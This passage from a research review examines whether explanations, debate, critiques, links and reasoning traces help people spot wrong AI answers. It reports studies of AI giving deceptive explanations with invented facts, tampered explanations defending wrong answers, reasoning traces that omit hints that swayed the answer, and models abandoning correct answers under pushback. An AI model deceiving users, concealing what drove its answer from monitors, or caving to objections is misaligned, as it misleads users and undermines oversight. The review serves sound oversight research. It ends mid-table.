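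In an unplanned analysis, Marusich and colleagues then looked at right and wrong predictions separately. People who saw only the predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. The explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and the researchers suggest this is why accuracy stayed the same.

That can only be part of the reason. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, even indiscriminate acceptance should raise accuracy. Accuracy would stay exactly the same only if acceptance of wrong predictions rose more than twice as much as acceptance of right ones. It seems more likely that reliance rose too little to produce a detectable change in accuracy, because the effect on reliance was modest.

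As Fok and Weld's account would predict, the paragraphs did not improve people's judgment. They contained interpretations of facts participants could already see in the table, and no argument about study time and absences can establish whether a particular student passed.

### Explanations that defend a wrong answer

GPT-4o's paragraphs supported its own predictions. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) instead consider an attacker who leaves an AI's wrong answer in place but changes the explanation so that people keep trusting the answer. For example, the attacker might tamper with the instructions that a hospital's software sends to a language model.

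In the experiment, 205 people each saw 40 exam questions from a range of subjects, with an AI's answer and an explanation of two to five sentences. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations in various styles, and the researchers discarded the ones that seemed least trustworthy. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and said what they based the rating on.

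| Answers rated | Average trust, wrong answer | Average trust, right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Participant relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Participant relied on prior knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
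| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |

Fan and colleagues emphasise the first row, in which wrong answers got almost as much trust as right ones. That row covers about 65% of the ratings. It leaves out many participants who knew that an answer was wrong, because they would usually have cited their own knowledge instead. Over all the ratings, right answers got about 0.37 points more trust than wrong ones.

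Participants clearly trusted right answers more than wrong ones in mathematics, history and law, but they trusted wrong answers more in medicine and business. Fan and colleagues suggest that people can scrutinise the logic of an argument more easily than a claim that sounds factual and authoritative. They also found that wrong answers kept the most trust when the explanation resembled ordinary expert writing, and generally kept less when it used flattery or emotional appeals.

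No group saw the answers without explanations, so the experiment can't show how much of the trust the explanations created. Participants also never had to accept or reject an answer. An average rating of 4.5 is only slightly above the midpoint of the scale, and many people who give that rating might still look for a second opinion.

An earlier experiment did compare AI verdicts with and without explanations. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and Groh (2024) showed 1,192 people news headlines along with an AI's verdict on whether each was true. People believed false headlines more, and true ones less, when the AI's wrong verdict came with a deceptive explanation than when it came alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than accurate, honest ones. One possible reason is that an honest explanation is limited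 to the evidence that exists, while a deceptive one can include made-up evidence that would settle the matter.

### What protects readers

Danry and colleagues found that readers gave less credence to deceptive explanations when they were logically invalid. An explanation is valid here if its reason, if true, would support the verdict. Suppose a headline correctly reports that a hospital has closed, and an AI calls it false. "The hospital is in a wealthy area" would be an invalid explanation, because hospitals in wealthy areas can close too, while "The hospital admitted patients this morning" would be valid even if the AI had made it up.

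So readers have some protection against bad inferences, but a deceiver can avoid them by inventing a fact that supports the conclusion. An AI can also invent such a fact by accident, as Step 3.5 Flash did when it supplied a model year for a car that Monica never drove.

Danry and colleagues also found that a tendency to think reflectively did not necessarily protect people. On the trick questions, however, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the wrong advice. One explanation for the difference is that people can work out the price of the ball by thinking carefully, but need a source or prior knowledge to establish whether a hospital admitted patients this morning. The exam results fit this explanation, because participants who relied on what they already knew trusted right answers 1.3 points more than wrong ones.

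### How persuasive AI has become

In these experiments, the AI wrote a short text once, and most participants had no way to argue with it. A conversation gives the AI many more chances to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included laypeople, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own issues, did research beforehand, practised live for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

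The effect extended to real donations. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising money for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage apparently came from how much information it could supply and how quickly. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. This may also explain why Marusich and colleagues found no benefit from stronger language. Their three kinds of explanation were about equally long and drew on the same table of facts, so the extremely persuasive version was worded more forcefully but contained little more information.

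If including more information makes a reply more persuasive, it also makes the reply harder to contest. When a reply contains 20 factual claims that each take a minute to look up, few people will spend 20 minutes checking them, and someone who disproves one still has 19 others to deal with. Counting the supporting facts can be a reasonable way to judge a conclusion, but only if the facts are true, which can't be determined from changes in people's opinions or donations. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models were persuasive even when they conveyed misinformation.

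### Persuading people of the truth

A persuasive AI can greatly improve people's accuracy when it is right. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, while wrong advice lowered it by 14. About half of the assistant's answers were wrong, but people with access to it still averaged about 51% accuracy, compared with 46% for people working alone. With effects of this size, an assistant would improve accuracy overall if it were right more than about 36% of the time, and one that was right 90% of the time would add about 21 points.

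AI can also correct false beliefs that people hold firmly. Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment in which conversations with an AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), and another in which information from a chatbot improved people's attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines (Altay and colleagues, 2023). Making all AI systems less persuasive would also make such conversations less beneficial.

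But the researchers in these cases chose conclusions they had good evidence for. A person talking to a chatbot has no such assurance. If the chatbot would argue just as effectively for a false conclusion, the fact that it convinced someone gives that person no reason to think it is right.

An explanation can both persuade and inform. Marusich and colleagues describe persuasion as communication intended to change people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour, and a speaker can do that by giving them accurate information. For contesting AI outputs, it matters whether an explanation helps people tell correct outputs from wrong ones or only makes them more likely to accept outputs.

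To measure this, an experiment needs both right and wrong answers, a group that sees no explanation, and a record of people's decisions as well as their ratings of trust. Shaw and Nave's assistant always gave a rationale, almost all the advice on the film questions was wrong, and Fan and colleagues had no comparison group and did not record decisions. The experiment by Marusich and colleagues has all three features, and its explanations seem to have persuaded people without informing them. Danry and colleagues' result is worse, because their deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones did.

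An explanation can still help people understand a model's reasoning. In an experiment described by Marusich and colleagues, Martens and colleagues (2025) turned technical explanations of a model's predictions into short stories. Readers understood the reasoning much better, but the stories had no effect on whether they agreed with the model.

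## Experiments with opposing arguments, critiques and sources

Every explanation in those experiments supported the answer it came with. Designers can instead give people material they can use to object, such as an argument against the answer, a list of possible flaws, or documents to check it against. People may recognise a good objection when they read it, even if they would never have thought of it themselves.

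### Arguments for and against a claim

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 online workers, in five groups of 16, to judge whether claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool readers, and half of the claims were false. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs picked by a search program, the third saw a short explanation from ChatGPT (then running on GPT-3.5) that included its verdict, and the fourth saw both. The fifth saw two ChatGPT texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

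| What people saw | Correct, all claims | Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Ten paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Explanation with verdict | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

People who saw the explanation were as accurate as people who read the paragraphs, and they took less than half as long. But they followed 65% of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts and did worse on those claims than people who had no help. ChatGPT based its verdicts on the same ten paragraphs and was right on 78% of the claims, so always copying its verdict would have been more accurate than either group.

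If these rates held for other models, people would make more correct judgments with the explanation than with the paragraphs whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, about 82% of judgments would be correct with the explanation and 77% with the paragraphs, but readers of the explanation would still accept two thirds of the model's errors.

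The two-sided text significantly reduced overreliance, but its readers were no more accurate overall than people who read the paragraphs. Hiding the verdict may explain some of the reduction, because these readers, unlike Palod and colleagues' readers, never learned which side the model favoured. Showing the paragraphs with the one-sided explanation also gave no advantage over the paragraphs alone.

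One of the claims shows how a two-sided text can help. It correctly stated that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Asked to refute it, ChatGPT argued that proposals for future missions meant that more than one spacecraft had visited, and that having 14 moons contradicted having more than 13. A reader can reject both arguments without knowing any astronomy. A stronger model would probably make fewer such mistakes when arguing for the false side, which would give the reader less help in judging which side is right.

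### Debate between two models

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two models defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments before a less capable judge. The proposal is based on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a version of debate with human judges. Before the debate, the judge records whether a claim seems true and how confident they are, from 0 to 100. One copy of GPT-4o then argues that the claim is true, citing reference sources, and another argues that it is false. The judge can question either debater, point out a problem or ask for clarification. After three rounds, the judge gives a final verdict, a new confidence figure and a written reason. The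 debaters find errors and state objections, so the judge only has to decide whether the objections are sound.

Early results for debate were encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues gave debaters a text that the judges could not see. Judges were more accurate after debates than after "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is right half the time. When the people arguing were more skilled, debate worked better and consultancy worked worse. Khan and colleagues (2024) also hid a text from the judges and found that debates between AI models helped people judge more accurately, especially when the models were more persuasive.

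*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with human judges. It recruited 507 people and used obscure scientific and technological topics instead of a hidden text. One pair of statements differed on whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or supported exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each wrote three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate.

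| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .028). That group started below the 50% expected by chance, so part of its gain may be a return to that level. The percentages imply that the group had about 92 members, too few to show that 57.6% is better than chance or better than the result with consultancy. The four debate groups together got about 59% right, which would be unlikely if debate had no effect, so the benefit is probably real but small.

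Carro and colleagues also asked weaker AI models the same questions without a debate. Five commercial models answered between 85% and 93% correctly, so a person who had asked one of them would have done far better than the people who read debates between copies of a stronger model. The result shows a disadvantage of debate when the model is usually right, because the judge never learns which answer the model would have given. It doesn't refute the case for debate, which is meant for situations where nobody can trust the model's own answer.

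After a debate, judgments made with more confidence were more often right. In a sample that pooled the debate group with people who also took part in a discussion, 61% of all judgments were right, compared with 74% of those made with a confidence of 75 or more. People who heard a single consultant became more confident without becoming more accurate. Combining individual answers into group votes weighted by confidence improved accuracy, and 65% of the votes were right. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate with one another, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

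If the two sides argue equally well, the judge can rely only on prior beliefs. A test of one-sided persuasion suggests that this could happen. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise or lower belief, and the truth had no consistent advantage. Participants rated the models that promoted conspiracies as more informative. However, later corrections reversed the effect, which gives some support to debate, because a debater on the true side supplies the correction immediately.

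### False and misplaced criticism

A critique is a model's written assessment of what may be wrong with an answer. It can help a reader find an error they would have missed, but it can also point to one that isn't there. Park and colleagues found that 90% of missing premises were caught, but that half of the sound reasoning also drew false alarms. If a critic with those rates reviewed 100 answers, 10 of them wrong because of a missing premise, it would object to 9 of the wrong answers and 45 of the right ones, so five of every six objections would be mistaken. A reader who trusted the critic would reject half of the right answers, and one who learned to ignore it would lose its help with the 9 wrong ones.

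A critique can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science and programming, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. It includes arguments that correctly call a program faulty but misidentify the fault. Most experiments on AI oversight record only the verdict, so they would count a judge who accepted such an argument as successful. But a programmer who checked the argument would find that the supposed fault didn't exist and might conclude that the program was fine.

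### Deferring to the model except when one knows better

People can also try to expose a model's weaknesses by questioning it. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who chatted with a model answered hard exam questions more accurately than the model alone or people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the conversations and found a simpler explanation for some of the benefit. On MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those who got it wrong had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. This pattern fits people answering on their own when they knew the answer and copying the model when they didn't. The message counts don't show that questioning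 the model did harm, because people probably ask more about harder questions. On another task, people had five minutes to answer questions about long stories, and few could have known the answers in advance. There, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy.

This strategy can look like good oversight even though the person evaluates no arguments. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest, while a model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person would score about 48 alone and the model 70. If the person answers the 30 familiar questions and copies the model on the others, they score 30 + 0.7 × 70 = 79, which is higher than either score alone.

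The nine extra points come from questions the person knows and the model gets wrong. With a model that is right 99% of the time, the gain falls to 0.3 points. The person also catches no errors on unfamiliar questions, where people most need help.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a pilot experiment with 192 people, who could question GPT-3.5 about difficult two-option questions. The model alone got 75% right. People who could only question it scored 69%, which was significantly worse. People who also saw an argument for each option scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

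### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Those participants had little time and no outside sources, so the main experiment gave people more time and let them consult sources. The researchers recruited 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated the probability that each option was right and then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final estimate.

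Half of the participants also received research guidance from GPT-4. This was a list of questions to investigate when testing its answer, much like a critique in question form. The guidance didn't improve accuracy, as people with it got 73% right and people without it got 74% (p = .19). GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so after roughly 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every answer.

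The poor quality of the guidance partly explains this. Experts reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged that only 39% of its suggested lines of inquiry would lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure was still only 55% for the suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

More troublingly, research made people more confident, on average, in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. One participant who became more confident in a wrong answer explained that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

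That reasoning is partly sound. If 75 of 100 AI answers are right and research exposes one in five of the wrong ones, it exposes 5 answers, and 75 of the remaining 95 are right. Someone who finds nothing against an answer can reasonably raise their confidence in it from 75% to 79%. But their confidence in the 5 exposed answers should fall to zero, so their average confidence across all 25 wrong answers should fall to about 63%. In the experiment, average confidence in the wrong answers went up.

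Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. Participants' written comments fit this, but the experiment can't rule out other causes. People may have started out trusting GPT-4 too little, or the material they found online may have misled those without legal or medical training. A group that did the research without seeing GPT-4's answer would have helped separate these possibilities.

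The study also shows why the choice of comparison matters in debate research. Debate helps judges more than a consultant who is wrong half the time, but the assistants people use are right much more often. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges more than hearing a leading model argue for its own answer.

### Sources and contradictions

Chatbots commonly provide links, which let people check an answer without a long search. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions, each with an answer from an invented assistant called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation of up to 180 words, three links, both or neither.

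| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 0.97 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 1.07 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 | 1.32 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 | 1.37 |

People who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had picked questions on which people tend to guess wrong. Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Links alone made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, though they still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong ones.

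The main reason is that people usually didn't open the links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on one, and people opened a link about a quarter of the times they could. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and 20% for people without links. More careful participants may have been more likely to click, so the links may have helped less than this comparison suggests.

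Some explanations accidentally gave readers grounds for an objection. In one case, Theta's answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at 430 million, which makes the share roughly half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions like this. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed from the other nine in other ways.

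Links can be useless or harmful if they don't support the answer. The experiment tested favourable conditions, since all the links were real and relevant and most led to accurate information. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which AI search engines often made statements that their sources did not support. Participants opened no links on three occasions in four, and in those cases an irrelevant link would have looked just as good. Some participants said that the presence of links alone made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because they had no links. In the Wikipedia experiment, Si and colleagues found that people often trusted an explanation because it quoted Wikipedia, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

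### Disclaimers, highlights and withheld answers

Other designs only encourage people to be careful, without offering a counterargument or source. Bo and colleagues tested three of them on 400 people, who first answered each question alone and then saw advice from GPT-4o. One added a sentence reminding people to verify the information. Another highlighted words in red or pink if the model had assigned them a low probability. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the model's argument.

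The results for LSAT logic questions cover only cases in which the person and the AI had disagreed.

| Advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Discrimination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three designs reduced overreliance, but only the disclaimer significantly improved the discrimination ratio (p = .04). The other two appear to have also made people more suspicious of good advice, although that change was not statistically significant. If the rates are accurate, highlighting would lower the share of sound decisions from about 64% to 53% in a setting where the AI is right in nine of ten disagreements.

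The disclaimer did best, which is odd because it was the same for every answer and so could not indicate which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the question, which would help only those able to solve it. The result may also be due to chance, because the researchers compared three designs on several measures and each person answered only two logic questions. The disclaimer did not improve discrimination on a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar from photographs. Bo and colleagues also warn that people may stop noticing a disclaimer they see every day.

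In the bean task, people given advice without the answer had to finish the calculation themselves, which nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to the original question. They moved towards helpful estimates 67% of the time, compared with 91% for ordinary advice, and towards unhelpful ones 57% of the time, compared with 85%. As with the cognitive forcing designs in the meal experiment, the extra effort made people use the advice less without clearly making them better at choosing when to use it.

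### What each aid asks of the reader

These experiments used different tasks and models, so their percentages can't be used to rank the aids. They do show what a reader must do to use each aid and where it is likely to fail.

| Aid | Effect on telling right from wrong | Time | What the reader needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments for and against | Less overreliance, but no more accurate than reading passages | Two short texts | The ability to spot the weaker argument | Both sides sound equally good |
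| Debate | A small gain over unaided judgment | Up to 600 words in the largest study | The same, plus attention to the rebuttals | The false side argues as well as the true one |
| AI-written research questions | No gain | About 20 minutes per question | Enough background to recognise contrary evidence | The search turns up nothing either way |
| Links to sources | A modest gain | 10 to 30 seconds more on average | Willingness to open and read them | The source is irrelevant or doesn't support the claim |
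| Disclaimer | A gain on logic questions only | Almost none | The ability to work out the answer | The reader lacks that ability or ignores the warning |

The aids also differ in where the evidence comes from. In a debate or critique, a model chooses the facts and can invent one for either side, whereas a reader who opens a link sees something the model did not write. Sources therefore protect better against invented facts. Opposing arguments are more useful when everyone has the same facts but disagrees about what follows from them. Rudge could expose a false citation in the Deloitte report by looking for the book, but an opposing argument about whether the book was relevant would have distracted him from the fact that it did not exist.

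The time an aid takes also matters more to some people than to others. A loan officer who handles 50 applications a day can't spend 20 minutes researching each one, and may reasonably open sources only when something looks wrong. An applicant has only one decision to contest and good reason to spend an afternoon on it, so they could make better use of the slower aids if the lender makes them available.

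## Tests of whether models report their reasons and how they answer objections

Finding a bad step in a model's reasoning helps a reader correct the answer only if the answer depended on that step. The model must also be able to tell good objections from bad ones, because if it accepts every objection, it will abandon right answers along with wrong ones. Researchers can test both the reasoning and the response to objections without human judges, by changing a model's input and checking whether its answer changes.

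### Planting a hint

To measure faithfulness, researchers need to know what influenced an answer, so they add a hint to the question themselves. Suppose a model answers a chemistry question with C. The researchers ask the question again but add that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B, which is wrong. If the model now answers B, the hint probably caused the change. Among answers that switch this way, the faithfulness rate is the share whose reasoning traces acknowledge the hint.

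The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that biasing features in a prompt, such as an answer attributed to an authority, changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning. Chen and colleagues (2025) later tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

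Young adapted the six hints for 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and gave each model 498 multiple-choice questions. Several of the models were released in late 2025 and early 2026. Two automated methods classified the traces. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other searched the traces for telltale phrases and passed unclear cases to three other models.

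| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4's judgment | Acknowledged, by phrase search and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question give this as the answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |
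| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By Claude's judgment, the rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not clearly more faithful. The newer of the two DeepSeek models scored higher, as did the newer of Alibaba's two Qwen models. But the two studies don't show that faithfulness has improved since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the figure that Chen and colleagues reported for it. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a different classifier and possible updates to the model.

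The two classifiers' results differ most for the professor. The phrase search counts any trace that mentions the professor's belief, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning relied on it. Someone looking for grounds to object may need only the mention, because it shows that the prompt contained an opinion they can question. The higher figure is arguably more relevant for that purpose.

Another reason the lowest figure may be too low is that Young asked each version of a question once, so an answer that switched by chance would count as influenced by the hint. With the sixth hint, which only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, answers switched in 186 of almost 6,000 runs. If as many answers switched by chance with the earlier-conversation hint, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases. Removing them could raise its rate from 35.5% to about 50%.

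None of these 12 models is among today's leading commercial ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, which is a leading commercial model, is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Leaving something out

Researchers disagree about what it proves when a model's reasoning trace doesn't mention a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that traces can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They still consider traces useful for communication and monitoring, but want anyone who relies on a trace as an explanation to verify it first.

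Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that a trace that doesn't mention the hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A language model's computation runs along many paths at once, and any prose account of it has to leave something out. They ran other tests on traces that had failed the hint test. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. It did for more than 20% of the traces in many settings and for up to 72% in one, which suggests that those traces influenced the answers even though they never mentioned the hint.

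Zaman and Srivastava also generated many traces for each question. With the professor hint, Google's small Gemma-3 model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 traces almost 90% of the time. Two of Meta's small Llama models stayed below 50%. When the hints were in tags or visual markers, generating more traces hardly increased mentions of the hint for any of the three models. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise for the professor hint as a sign of incompleteness, but that distinction is little help to a user who sees only one trace. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 traces would include at least one mention about 89% of the time, but a user who saw one trace would still miss it 87% of the time.

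Their most useful test for people who want to object to an output separates a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning trace. Suppose a model gives answer B a probability of 10% without the hint. The researchers add the hint but keep the trace the model wrote without it, and the probability rises to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 points. They then remove the hint and supply the trace the model wrote with it. If the probability is now 35%, the trace alone has an effect of 25 points.

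In the real experiments with the professor hint, traces that never mentioned the hint still had a significant effect of this kind on all three small models. Hints in tags mostly acted directly, while visual markers mostly acted through the trace. If a hint acts through the trace, the trace must contain something that favours B, and a reader may be able to object to that without knowing about the professor. If the hint acts directly, the model will still answer B after the trace is corrected.

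The model that judged whether traces mentioned hints was unreliable, which weakens the evidence. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests on traces that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusions.

### Tasks that need written steps

The research organisation METR defends traces on different grounds. Its experiments in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) suggest that traces might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. METR compares a trace to a scratchpad that helps a model with long chains of memory or planning. A person can add 7 and 5 in their head but needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and the paper will then show most of the important steps. By the same logic, hint tests may make traces look worse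 than they are on harder work, because a model can follow a tip about a multiple-choice question without writing any steps.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether models depend more on their written steps when a task is hard. They took questions that Google's Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, introduced an error into one step of its solution, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue.

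| Questions | Model's normal accuracy | Wrong step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions on many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The first row is not fully comparable with the others, because the researchers altered numbers in the word problems but used false statements in the other tasks. They also tested the missing combinations. False statements in the word problems led to wrong answers 6.5% of the time, and altered numbers in harder, multi-step arithmetic did so 64.5% of the time. The difficulty of the task mattered far more than the type of error.

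The other cases are less clear. A model that continues correctly after a wrong step may have ignored its written work, or it may have noticed the error and fixed it. Jia and Mu asked an AI judge to distinguish the two, and the share it classed as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on how they worded its instructions. One of the models they tested had been trained on reasoning and let fewer errors through in general, so its resistance to a planted error is poor evidence that its traces don't affect its answers.

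The models in this experiment are also small and date from 2024 and early 2025. A stronger model may not need written steps to solve a problem that Gemma-2 could solve only with them. If METR's argument is right, then as models improve, tasks will have to be harder for traces to be informative, and more of ordinary users' questions may be too easy.

### Correcting a reason that made no difference

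*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for 15% of 80. The model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, then writes 80 × 0.2 = 12, and answers 12. The answer is right, but both steps are wrong, since the multiplier should be 0.15 and 80 × 0.2 is 16. If a reader objected to the multiplier, the model could change it to 0.15, but the answer would still be 12 because the model didn't get it by multiplying by 0.2.

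A stated reason that differs from the real one does no harm when the answer is right. But suppose Kenji applies to an employer that screens applicants with a language model, which rejects him and writes that he has too little experience. He proves that the file left out two years of work. The model corrects the sentence and rejects him again for "limited leadership skills". If the model rejected him because of his race, his objection has corrected the stated reason but not the cause of the error. Even if a manager overrules the model and hires him, the next applicant of his race faces the same screening. The employer could learn more by running his application again with only the race changed than by disputing the stated reasons.

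Something similar can happen in the hint test. A user may refute the chemistry in a trace that argues for B, but the professor's opinion is still in the conversation, and the model can write another argument for B.

Flawed steps can also lead readers to reject correct answers. Advani analysed 10,734 traces from three small models and found flawed reasoning behind 50% to 69% of their correct answers, depending on the model. AI judges scored the traces against a strict threshold, where one wrong step in four was enough for a trace to count as flawed. But if the figures are roughly right, a reader who rejected every answer with a faulty step would reject a large share of the correct ones. Larger models probably make fewer such errors, though Advani did not test any.

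### Summaries in place of traces

Many users never see the trace. When Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) collected models' reasoning for *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned only encrypted text, so they had to leave its reasoning out of the analysis. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned summaries generated by the providers. The paper cites Panfilov and colleagues (2026), who show that such summaries can be unfaithful to the reasoning they shorten. Even when a trace includes the real reason, then, the summary may omit it.

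Young's comparison of full traces with final answers indicates how much the traces can add. Across the 12 open-weight models, words associated with the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. For DeepSeek-R1, they were 95.5% and 72.5%. These figures are approximate because they come from keyword counts, but the gap of almost 60 points across all the models is too large for the method alone to explain.

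A user who sees only the answer would therefore usually not know that a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key had influenced it. A good summary could include this in one sentence. Whether it does depends on the provider, and people outside the company can't compare the summary with an encrypted trace. To check it, they would need some other record, such as a log of the system's actions.

### Disagreeing with a model without giving a reason

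The second group of tests measures how models respond to a user's objection. In a pushback test, a model answers a question, the user disagrees, and the researchers score the model's answer again. In early work, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that five leading assistants consistently shifted towards answers that users suggested. Laban and colleagues (2023) found that models often abandoned correct answers when challenged, and that the wording of the challenge mattered.

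Most of this research counted only the right answers models dropped. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) also counted the wrong answers they corrected. After each multiple-choice answer, the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and gave no argument. The model could then write a reply before choosing its final answer. Lee varied the maximum length of this reply from 96 to 1,024 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The lowest limit allowed only a few sentences, and the highest was enough for nearly all replies to finish.

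| Model and questions | Reply limit (tokens) | Right at first | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
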